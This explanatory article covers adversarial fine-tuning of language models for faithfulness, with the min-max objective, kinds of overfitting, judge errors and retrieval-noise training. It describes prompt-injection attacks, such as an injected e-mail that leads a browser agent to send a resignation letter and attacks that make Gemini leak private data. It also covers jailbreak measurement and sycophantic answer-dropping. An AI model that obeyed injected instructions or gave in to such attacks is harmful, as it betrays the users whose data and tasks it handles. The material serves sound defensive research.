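# Adversarial fine-tuning for faithfulness: training language models on their own worst-case inputs

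## What it means to train a model on its own worst-case inputs

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an already trained model behave more reliably. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, pair each one with the output they wanted, and continue training on those pairs. The method comes from image classification, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Developers of language models now use it to train behaviours such as basing an answer on the document the user supplied, or following instructions from the user and not from the e-mails the model reads.

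The word "adversarial" refers to the search for the worst-case input. Of the inputs that count as fair, this is the one on which the model's loss or failure score is highest. In practice, developers have to settle for the worst input they find.

One reason to train a model on its own worst-case inputs is that rewording a question can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, a passage about a former granary in Duisburg and asked for the building's original purpose. The model correctly answered that it had served as a granary for a freight company. A search program then reworded the question to ask for "the initial intent behind the creation" of the building, and the model answered that the intent was to transform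 the technology of concrete silo construction. The passage says that the construction changed silo technology, but not that this was the reason for building it. The passage was the same both times, and most people would take the two questions to mean the same thing.

A developer who tests only the first wording will count the model as faithful on this question. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the second.

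### Four kinds of faithfulness

An output is faithful if it agrees with what it is meant to follow, which in the granary case is a document. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents, places them in the model's input and has the model answer from them. If the answer contains something the documents do not support, researchers call it an intrinsic hallucination.

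An output can also be unfaithful to the evidence because the model shifts towards what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model may drop a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right".

Faithfulness also applies to the reasons a model gives, which should match whatever actually produced its answer. A model may reach its answer because of a hint in the question and then write an explanation that never mentions the hint. This kind of faithfulness is the hardest to check, because experimenters can't see the real reasons in the text and have to infer them.

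Finally, an output can depart from the user's task. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to replace that task with another by planting text in the material a model reads. OpenAI compares this to phishing and says its defences aim to carry out "the user's intended task even when someone is trying to mislead ...". *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) formally divides the input into a trusted command and untrusted data, and the attacker can write only in the data.

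Refusing harmful requests is a different behaviour from faithfulness. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that is meant to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A model could refuse every such request and still follow an injected instruction to forward its user's private mail to a stranger, because that instruction breaks no content rule. Refusal is still relevant because much of the evidence on adversarial training of language models concerns it. How far that evidence applies to faithfulness is an open question each time someone relies on it.

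### The training loop

The procedure has six steps, which the granary case can illustrate.

1. Choose the behaviour. The answer should contain only what the passage supports.
2. Define the allowed set, that is, the changes to an input that count as fair. Here it holds every rewording that keeps the meaning of the question and leaves the passage alone.
3. Search for failures. A program proposes rewordings, runs the model on each, and keeps those that produce an unsupported answer.
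4. Obtain the desired output. A person or another model writes the answer that the passage does support.
5. Train on the pairs of failing input and desired output, mixed with ordinary training data.
6. Search again, because the updated model has different weak points.

Training without the ordinary data in step 5 can make a model worse even on the hard cases. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, trained Llama 3 8B to withstand reworded questions, then repeated the training without the ordinary examples. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's. Removing the ordinary examples lowered that rate from 17.9% to 11.4% averaged over all wordings, and from 5.0% to 0.3% on the worst wording of each question.

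*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran a full version of the loop against prompt injection while developing Gemini 2.5. The team first generated a large and varied set of conversations in which the model uses tools such as e-mail or a calendar and comes across private information. Automated attack programs then wrote injected texts to make the model leak that information, and another program used the successful ones to generate many thousands more. To get the desired outputs, the team reran the same cases with a warning in the prompt, kept the responses in which the attack failed, and used a classifier to discard any that still showed signs of obeying the injection. The remaining responses simply did what the user had asked. The team fine-tuned the model on these and added reinforcement learning,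 in which a model produces its own responses and training strengthens the ones that score well.

The clearest example of step 6 comes from a product already in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises its draft. One attack found this way was an e-mail that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that succeed against the current version.

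### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model weights that give the lowest average loss on the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a problem with a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

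The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the pairs $(x,y)$ come, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the allowed set of such changes.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from $y$.

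The inner problem in the formula is to attack the model by finding, for each input, the allowed change that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer problem is to train the model against this attack by adjusting the weights to lower the average of those worst losses over the data.

Mądry and colleagues valued the formula because it defines a goal that does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it requires finding the true inner maximum. A search that stops short of that maximum underestimates the worst-case loss and makes the model look safer than it is.

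Good search methods exist for images because a picture is a list of numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change every pixel slightly to raise the loss fastest, then take a small step in that direction and repeat, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

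Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the older, single-step version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* because earlier searches were too slow to run inside a training loop. They weighted the losses on clean and attacked inputs equally and computed new attacks against the current weights throughout training. On handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, however, its average confidence in the wrong label was still 81.4%.

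### From labels to behaviour

Moving this scheme from image labels to the behaviour of a language model strains every part of it.

The first difficulty is searching for the worst-case input, because text is discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "purpose" to "intent", so a program cannot take a small step in the direction of higher loss. It has to try many substitutions and run the model on each. Gong and colleagues report that searching this way during training takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as their alternative, in which a language model writes the hard example in one go. Fu and Barez avoid discrete text by adding a numerical change to the model's internal activations, where small steps are possible, and treating the result as if the input had been reworded. They look for the largest change that leaves the model's loss on the right answer almost the same, hoping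 that this limit preserves the meaning. They use this method because the worst wording differs from model to model, and the usual statistics, such as how improbable a sentence is, do not identify it.

Language tasks also lack a single correct label $y$. An image of a 7 has one correct label, but a question about a granary can have many acceptable answers, and a long summary can have even more, so someone must choose which one to train on. Shi and colleagues had Gemini produce the corrected responses itself because they wanted training to change whether the model obeys an injection without changing how it writes.

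Developers also need another way to recognise failures because they have no label to compare against. They usually use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade outputs. The formula's single loss is then replaced by two objectives, as the search tries to raise the judge's failure score and supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on one chosen answer. Lowering that loss usually lowers the failure score too, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

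Judge models make mistakes that a search for worst-case inputs can exploit. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attacks can manipulate such judges and that their resistance depends heavily on the wording of the grading prompt and the choice of model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the outputs of attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and the task was to recognise harm, not unfaithfulness. The more general finding is that an attack that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever the judge marks as a success will collect the judge's errors, which become training data when the attack is part of a training loop.

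Judging whether a document supports an answer seems to be easier. Sharma and colleagues had two people check their judge on 150 examples. The judge's agreement with them on whether an answer was a hallucination was 0.80 for one person and 0.86 for the other, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The allowed set is also harder to define exactly for language. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ can be a limit on how far any pixel may move, which a computer can check exactly. For questions, the natural limit is "same meaning", which is a matter of judgement. Sharma and colleagues allow a rewording only if a judge model finds that it and the original question entail each other. On this point the judge agreed less well with the two people, at 0.68 and 0.64, and the people agreed no better with each other, at 0.63. Some of the rewordings printed in the paper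 show why. In two of them, the meaning arguably changed, and a reader could side with the model. In one, "the total number of shares of common stock" became "the total number per share of common stock", and the model replied that it could not answer. In the other, the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake became the "leading theory" of what triggered it, although a leading theory need not be the initial one.

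An allowed set that is too loose harms training as well as measurement, because the training pairs then teach the model to give the same answer to questions that differ in meaning. Substitutes that take less compute than the entailment check are very loose. When Sharma and colleagues used a sentence-similarity measure with a low threshold, one search appeared to defeat Gemma 3 1B on every question, but the entailment check rejected 93% of those successes.

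### Augmentation and fixed lists of attacks

Data augmentation and training on random noise are common practices that are easy to mistake for adversarial fine-tuning, but neither searches for inputs that make the model fail. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted images or paraphrased questions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how much the search contributes by training networks on images with random noise of the same size as their attacks. Those networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of attacked images, about as many as a network with no such training. Most random changes are harmless, so the network learns little from them.

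For language, the advantage is less clear. Fu and Barez compared their method with training on 10,000 ordinary paraphrases. Averaged over all wordings, their method did better by about 1.7 percentage points on each of two models. On the worst wording, the two approaches were nearly level, at 2.0% against 1.8% on Llama 3 8B and 1.6% for both on Mistral 7B. The test had only 100 questions, so differences of that size are inconclusive.

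Training on a fixed list of attacks uses hostile inputs, but people write the list beforehand and it stays the same while the model changes. Gong and colleagues give an example from an existing defence against prompt injection. The user asks whether a forecast means a sunny or cloudy day, true or false, and the correct answer is "True". The injected command asks for a multiplication whose result is 98. A model can learn to avoid "98" just because it looks nothing like an answer to the user's question. If the injected command instead asks whether rain is likely, its answer is "False", which has the right form but is wrong for the user's question. Their method generates near misses like this and gives the nearest ones more weight. It falls between a fixed list and the full loop, because a language model writes the hard cases from a prompt without searching for the current model's failures.

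### Measuring the result

Suppose a model faithfully answers 90 of 100 clean questions, meaning questions that no attack has altered. Its clean accuracy is 90%. A developer then searches for rewordings that make the model answer unfaithfully, and finds them for 36 of those 90 questions. That leaves 54 faithful answers out of 100, so accuracy under attack is 54%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model fails. Sharma and colleagues count only the questions that the model answered faithfully to begin with, which gives 36 out of 90, or 40%. Dividing all failures by all questions gives 46% from the same data, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

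The attack success rate can also mislead on its own. Suppose that after training, the model gives 60 faithful answers on clean questions, and 48 of them stay faithful under attack. The attack success rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the model now gives fewer faithful answers under attack than it did before training.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a single attempt works one time in a hundred, at least one of 392 independent attempts will work 98% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak, based on the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for an older one, based on a single response. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no attack and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes outputs highly variable. For 83% of the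 requests, at least one response counted as a success.

Errors by the judge shift the rate too. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that the developer can expect to measure is then

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

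If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, training that lowers the true rate from 40% to 10% lowers the measured rate from 42% to 18%, so the training looks less effective than it was. Training can also look more effective than it was, because it may change the style of a model's answers and with it the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

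How well a success rate measures a defence also depends on where the attacks came from. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is revised in response to the defended model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues ran both on Gemini 2.5. Their static test used 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they let their attack programs work directly on Gemini 2.5, the strongest succeeded 53.6% of the time in an e-mail scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. They write that the static test alone would have led them to overrate the model's robustness.

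A held-out attack is a kind of attack that developers leave out of training and use only for testing. The calendar scenario was a new setting for the model, because the team had kept the calendar tool out of the training data. But the attack program that did best there had also helped produce the training attacks, so the kind of attack was not held out. Only a test with a new kind of attack can reveal overfitting to the attack, in which a model resists the attacks it saw in training but still fails on others that aim at the same behaviour.

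## What theory says about worst-case training and overfitting

A developer who solved the min-max problem exactly would not have to worry about overfitting to the attack, as long as attackers kept to the allowed set. For a classifier, the worst-case loss limits the share of inputs open to attack even when it is not close to zero. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the model picks a wrong label, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

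$$\text{share of inputs open to attack}\ \le\ \frac{\text{average worst-case loss}}{\log 2}.$$

An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would leave at most about 10% of inputs open to any allowed attack.

Results in practice fall well short of this. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. The loss that a developer measures can also be lower than the one in the formula, for three reasons.

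The search for worst-case inputs finds only some of the failures. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured how many it misses, using handwritten-digit networks small enough for an exact calculation. One network had 97.66% accuracy under a strong gradient attack, but its exact worst-case accuracy was 96.7%, so the attack had missed failures on about one image in a hundred. The exact calculation took too long for larger changes to the images or for harder datasets. The size of this gap is unknown for language models because even one question has far too many possible rewordings to try them all.

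The allowed set may also omit inputs that attackers use. For example, a set of every faithful rewording of a question excludes documents with a false sentence inserted and conversations in which the user insists that the answer is wrong. Even a perfect solution for the rewordings would not guarantee faithfulness on those inputs.

Finally, the judge may be wrong. If a judge model accepts an unfaithful answer, the search does not count it as a failure, so training does not correct it. Solving the min-max problem would then guarantee the judge's approval but not faithfulness. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that all three difficulties have grown since the field moved from image classifiers to language models, because the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

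### Three failures called overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Researchers who study adversarial training use "overfitting" for three different failures, and a test that reveals one can miss the others.

| Failure | The model does well on | The model fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | Training examples under the training attack | New examples under the same attack |
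| Catastrophic overfitting | A weak search of the allowed set | A stronger search of the same set |
| Overfitting to one attack family | Attacks of the kind used in training | Attacks of other kinds |

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and found robust overfitting. Error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, just after the first cut in the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would not have noticed the overfitting.

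The network fits the worst-case versions of particular training images in ways that do not help on other images. It is less clear why this does so much more damage than in ordinary training. Larger networks had lower error throughout, but the gap between their best and final error remained. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but no single remedy did much better than stopping early, when error on held-out attacked examples is lowest. Early stopping alone matched nearly all the reported gains from newer training algorithms.

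Catastrophic overfitting appears when developers save computation by training on the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. It got 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under an attack with 50 small steps and ten random starting points.

The single step follows the gradient at the original image, so it finds a harmful change only if the loss changes smoothly nearby. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the network until the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes, even though those changes still fool the network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) calls this gradient masking. It can set in abruptly. In one run reported in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against a ten-step attack collapsed around the thirteenth pass through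 the data, just as accuracy against the single-step attack jumped.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples covered too little of the allowed set. A single step from the original image moves each pixel by the full permitted amount or not at all, so the examples include no changes in between. When they started each step from a random point in the allowed set, accuracy under the strong attack rose from 0% to 44%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the step was large enough to push the changes back to the edge of the set. They concluded that a weak search can be enough for training if its examples cover the whole allowed set, but that testing needs a strong one. Running the strong attack on a few training images is enough to catch the collapse. Researchers are still working on preventing it, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain single-step training as a baseline for comparing methods.

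A model can pass both of those checks and still be overfitted to one attack family. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against small changes spread over all the pixels, and its accuracy under this attack was 71.0%. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between that attack and one that limits only the total change, which permits large changes to a few pixels. Accuracy fell to 16.4%. It fell to 8.7% when the second attack was instead a small rotation or shift of the image.

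Their network for handwritten digits shows how this can happen. Most pixels in those images are black, and the first layer had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. Small changes to many pixels stayed under the threshold and had no effect, but an attacker could exceed it by concentrating the change on a few pixels. Because the gradient is zero below the threshold, this shortcut also made most gradient-based attacks of the other kinds fail. The network therefore seemed to resist those kinds of attack until Tramèr and Boneh tried versions that use no gradients. Gong and colleagues warn that language models can learn a similar shortcut, avoiding an injected answer merely because it looks out of place.

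### When the attacker can choose

Suppose attackers have three kinds of attack, A, B and C, and each makes a model fail on 60% of inputs. A developer trains the model on attack A, and the failure rate drops to 2% on A, 45% on B and 58% on C. The model is now 98% robust when tested on A, and 65% robust on average across the three attacks. But an attacker who is free to choose can still succeed on 58% of inputs by always using C, almost as many as before the training.

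The true figure is higher if the attacks succeed on different inputs. With $r_i$ as the failure rate under attack $i$, and an attacker who picks the best attack for each input,

$$\max_i r_i\ \le\ r_{\text{any}}\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i r_i\Big).$$

If A and B succeed only where C does, the attacker's success rate is 58%. If the three succeed independently, the rate is $1-0.98\times0.55\times0.42$, or 77%. If their successes overlap as little as possible, the rate is 100%, because the three individual rates add up to 105%.

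Tramèr and Boneh define both the average and the worst-of-any measure, and they consider the second more natural for security. They trained models on several attacks at once by generating every kind of attack for each image and training on the most damaging one. Against the pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.1% when the attacker could choose the attack. Judging by separate models, each trained on one attack, accuracy could have reached 66.2% if resisting one attack did not interfere with resisting the other. Average accuracy over the two attacks was 64.1%, close to the 61.1%, so mostly the same images were vulnerable to both.

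Training on each attack separately still leaves out combinations of them. A model trained on both pixel changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### Trade-offs with clean accuracy and between attacks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that resistance to attack can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They used an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is shifted by a tiny amount $\eta$ towards the correct class. Pooling enough weak features gives more than 99% accuracy.

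The attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta$. This barely changes the strong feature but makes the weak ones point to the wrong class. A classifier that relies on the weak features drops below 1% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is more than four points lower than the first classifier's.

No cleverer classifier can escape the problem. Take an input of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features point to −1, and it looks just like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer. If it gets the rare clean input right, it gets the attacked one wrong, and inputs of the attacked kind are 19 times as common. With $p$ as the reliability of the strong feature, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with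 clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$, a model with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and a model with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data does not change these limits.

Tramèr and Boneh gave the same task a second attacker, who can reverse the strong feature but has too small a budget to reverse all the weak ones. Every classifier then has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1. They caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that vulnerability is inevitable in practice.

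The proof also depends on which altered inputs count as adversarial examples. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the ones in this task don't qualify under its own definition. The objection is a good one, because someone who knew how the data were generated would also assign the altered input to the other class. On that view, the set of allowed alterations is too broad, and the classifier has made no mistake.

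On real images, worst-case training measurably reduces accuracy on clean inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the model already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The paper's training method, TRADES, has one term for each part and a weight that balances them. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

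These figures describe particular training methods, and better methods might avoid the trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on handwritten digits.

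### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers, so their percentages do not predict anything about a language model. The inequality for an attacker who can choose still applies to language models, because it is arithmetic and holds for any failure rates measured on the same inputs.

The reasoning behind the clean-accuracy trade-off applies partly to faithfulness training. Robustness reduces accuracy when a cue is useful on clean inputs but an attacker can fake it. A user's objection is such a cue. People who say "I don't think that's right" are sometimes correct, so a model that learns to ignore every objection loses information. But rewording a question without changing its meaning adds no information about the answer, so this reasoning gives no grounds to expect that resisting the rewording would make a model less accurate.

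Robust overfitting can occur whenever training repeats the same examples many times. Developers can check for it by measuring attack success on held-out questions at several points during training. Gradient masking in the strict sense requires a gradient-based attack, but any training loop could produce a model that defeats only a weak search. The random start that helped with images has no simple counterpart for text, because there is no obvious way to sample evenly from all rewordings of a question.

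### Why training on altered embeddings might help

Theoretical work on language models themselves is recent and relies on heavy simplification. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training shifts these numbers to make the model fail, which takes far less computation than searching through text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, examine why this training helps models refuse jailbreaks made of ordinary text, even though no user can type a shifted embedding.

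Fu and Wang study a much simpler system, a single attention layer with its non-linear step removed. Its "prompt" is a list of $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship, followed by a new input whose value the system must predict. This is a model of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every worked example by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, to imitate a jailbreak that adds a hostile string to the end of a request. Fu and Wang prove that

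$$\text{expected error under attack}\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that produces the embeddings. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each of $d$ directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The $\mathcal{O}$ notation omits constant factors. A larger $\epsilon$ in training makes the first term smaller, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why shifting embeddings protects against changes to the input itself.

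The bound supports this explanation only loosely. It is an upper limit on the error, so the error need not fall when the bound does. The singular values belong to the trained matrix, which may itself change with $\epsilon$, and the last term does not shrink. The formula for the trained system also implies that, for a fixed embedding matrix, its predictions approach zero for every input as $\epsilon$ grows, and a system that always predicts zero is useless even though attacks cannot change its predictions.

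The assumptions are also far from a real language model, which has dozens of layers with non-linear steps and reads discrete words. The proof needs normally distributed inputs, exactly linear answers, special starting weights, and an easier substitute for the original training objective. Fu and Wang reply that earlier work found similar behaviour in linear and ordinary attention, and that real models also produce embeddings by multiplying by a matrix. The second similarity is closer, but replacing a word jumps from one fixed embedding to another, while the theory assumes a shift of any size up to a limit.

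An earlier analysis of this type, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), made a prediction that is easier to test. It links robustness to the ratio between the square root of the hostile string's length in testing and its length in training. Resisting a string four times as long would therefore require training on one only twice as long. In experiments, the correlation between this ratio and robustness was not significant on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, although training on short strings still held attack success on those models to 50% or less.

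Fu and Wang's bound also suggests a way to improve the training. Because the largest singular values raise the bound and a very small one does not lower it, they added a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean. They tested it on six open models with two to eight billion parameters, attacking each with 100 harmful requests and averaging the success rate over five attempts per request. To measure usefulness, they counted how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

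| Model and training | Success of an appended-string attack | Answers preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, original | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, continuous training | 12.6% | 36.7% |
| Vicuna 7B, with the penalty | 16.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continuous training | 3.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the penalty | 2.4% | 29.7% |

On Vicuna, the penalty appears to recover most of the lost usefulness for a small loss of robustness, but on Llama 3.1, usefulness fell further. The comparison does not isolate the penalty, because Fu and Wang also weighted the safety part of the objective at 0.1 in the runs with the penalty and 0.5 in the runs without it. The lower safety weight could by itself explain why Vicuna stayed more useful. When they varied the strength of the penalty fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0, neither robustness nor usefulness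 changed in a consistent direction. They attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales the updates, but a penalty with little effect would produce the same result.

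## Experiments on staying faithful to supplied documents

A model can learn to resist misleading passages without learning to read more carefully. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. They gave a paragraph an extra last sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph states that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks who was 38 in that game. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

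A program wrote these distractors by changing the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, adding a made-up answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. The program then kept the one sentence, out of up to five approved, that produced the model's worst answer.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models and scored them by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The average fell from 75.4% to 36.4% with the worst distractor sentence their search found. With an approved sentence picked at random, it fell to about 47%, so most of the drop came from having a distractor at all, and searching for the worst one added about ten points. People's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random distractors.

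Jia and Liang retrained one of the models on passages with distractors, and it then resisted new distractors made in the same way. But when they used different made-up answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model did almost as badly as the original. It had apparently overfit to one attack family, learning to ignore the last sentence and to reject particular wrong answers.

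### Questions written to fool a model

People can search for a model's failures too, and their questions vary more than a program's. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment in which 741 crowd workers wrote questions about the same set of short Wikipedia passages. Some workers tried to fool BERT, a language model of the time, and earned a 15-cent bonus for each question it got wrong. Others tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, and the rest wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. The researchers built training sets with the same number of questions about each passage, so that the sets differed only in how the questions were collected.

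They trained a third model, RoBERTa, on questions that had fooled BERT. On three older sets of adversarial questions, its exact-match accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than when it was trained on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions from the same experiment, it scored lower, at 67.9% against 74.4%. Models trained on adversarial questions also usually did worse across twelve other datasets.

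Most of the drop in score on ordinary questions came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. RoBERTa scored 72.5% when it trained on a random sample of everything the workers wrote while trying to fool BERT. Keeping only the successful attempts makes the training set less like the questions people normally ask. For instance, Kaushik and colleagues found that the adversarial questions more often required reasoning about numbers.

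Mixing in ordinary data, a step in the training loop, helped only with the kind of question the added data contained. The researchers added 23,100 questions from an existing dataset to both training sets. The adversarially trained RoBERTa then scored nearly as well as the other model on that dataset's test questions (72.6% against 73.0%), but it fell further behind on the ordinary questions written for the experiment (58.3% against 75.0%).

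The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a model benefits most from training on its own failures. ELECTRA models trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA did no better on the older adversarial sets than those trained on ordinary questions. However, the workers attacked a fixed model and did not go on to attack the retrained one, so these results cover only one round of attack and retraining.

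### Training on the worst of four versions

Retrieval systems often supply a useful passage together with useless or false ones. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, applied the min-max objective to this problem. Their method, RAAT, starts from a passage that contains the correct answer and adds one of three kinds of noise:

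- Relevant noise is a passage that the search returned for the same question but that lacks the answer.
- Irrelevant noise is a passage that the search returned for some other question.
- Counterfactual noise is a second passage that did contain the answer, with a wrong name or number put in its place.

Each training question therefore comes in four versions, one with the correct passage alone and three with noise added. For each version, the program computes the loss on the correct answer, averaged over the words or pieces of words in it. Training then uses the largest of the four losses plus a penalty on the spread between the largest and the smallest:

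$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

Suppose the loss is 0.4 with the correct passage alone, 0.5 with irrelevant noise, 0.9 with relevant noise and 1.3 with counterfactual noise. Fang and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.1, so the result is

$$1.3 + 0.1\times(1.3-0.4)^2 = 1.3 + 0.081 = 1.381.$$

Ordinary training on all four versions would use their average loss, 0.775, and give each version the same influence. In RAAT, the two middle versions have no influence on this step. The penalty is meant to stop the model from specialising in one kind of noise, but the model can also reduce the spread by doing worse on the easiest version. In this example, raising the smallest loss by 0.01 would lower the total by about 0.0018. This incentive is weak, and because the model uses the same weights for all four versions, learning from the hardest one will often improve the easiest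 one too.

The full method doubles this loss and adds a second one for the errors of a small extra layer, which has to identify which of the four versions the model has just read.

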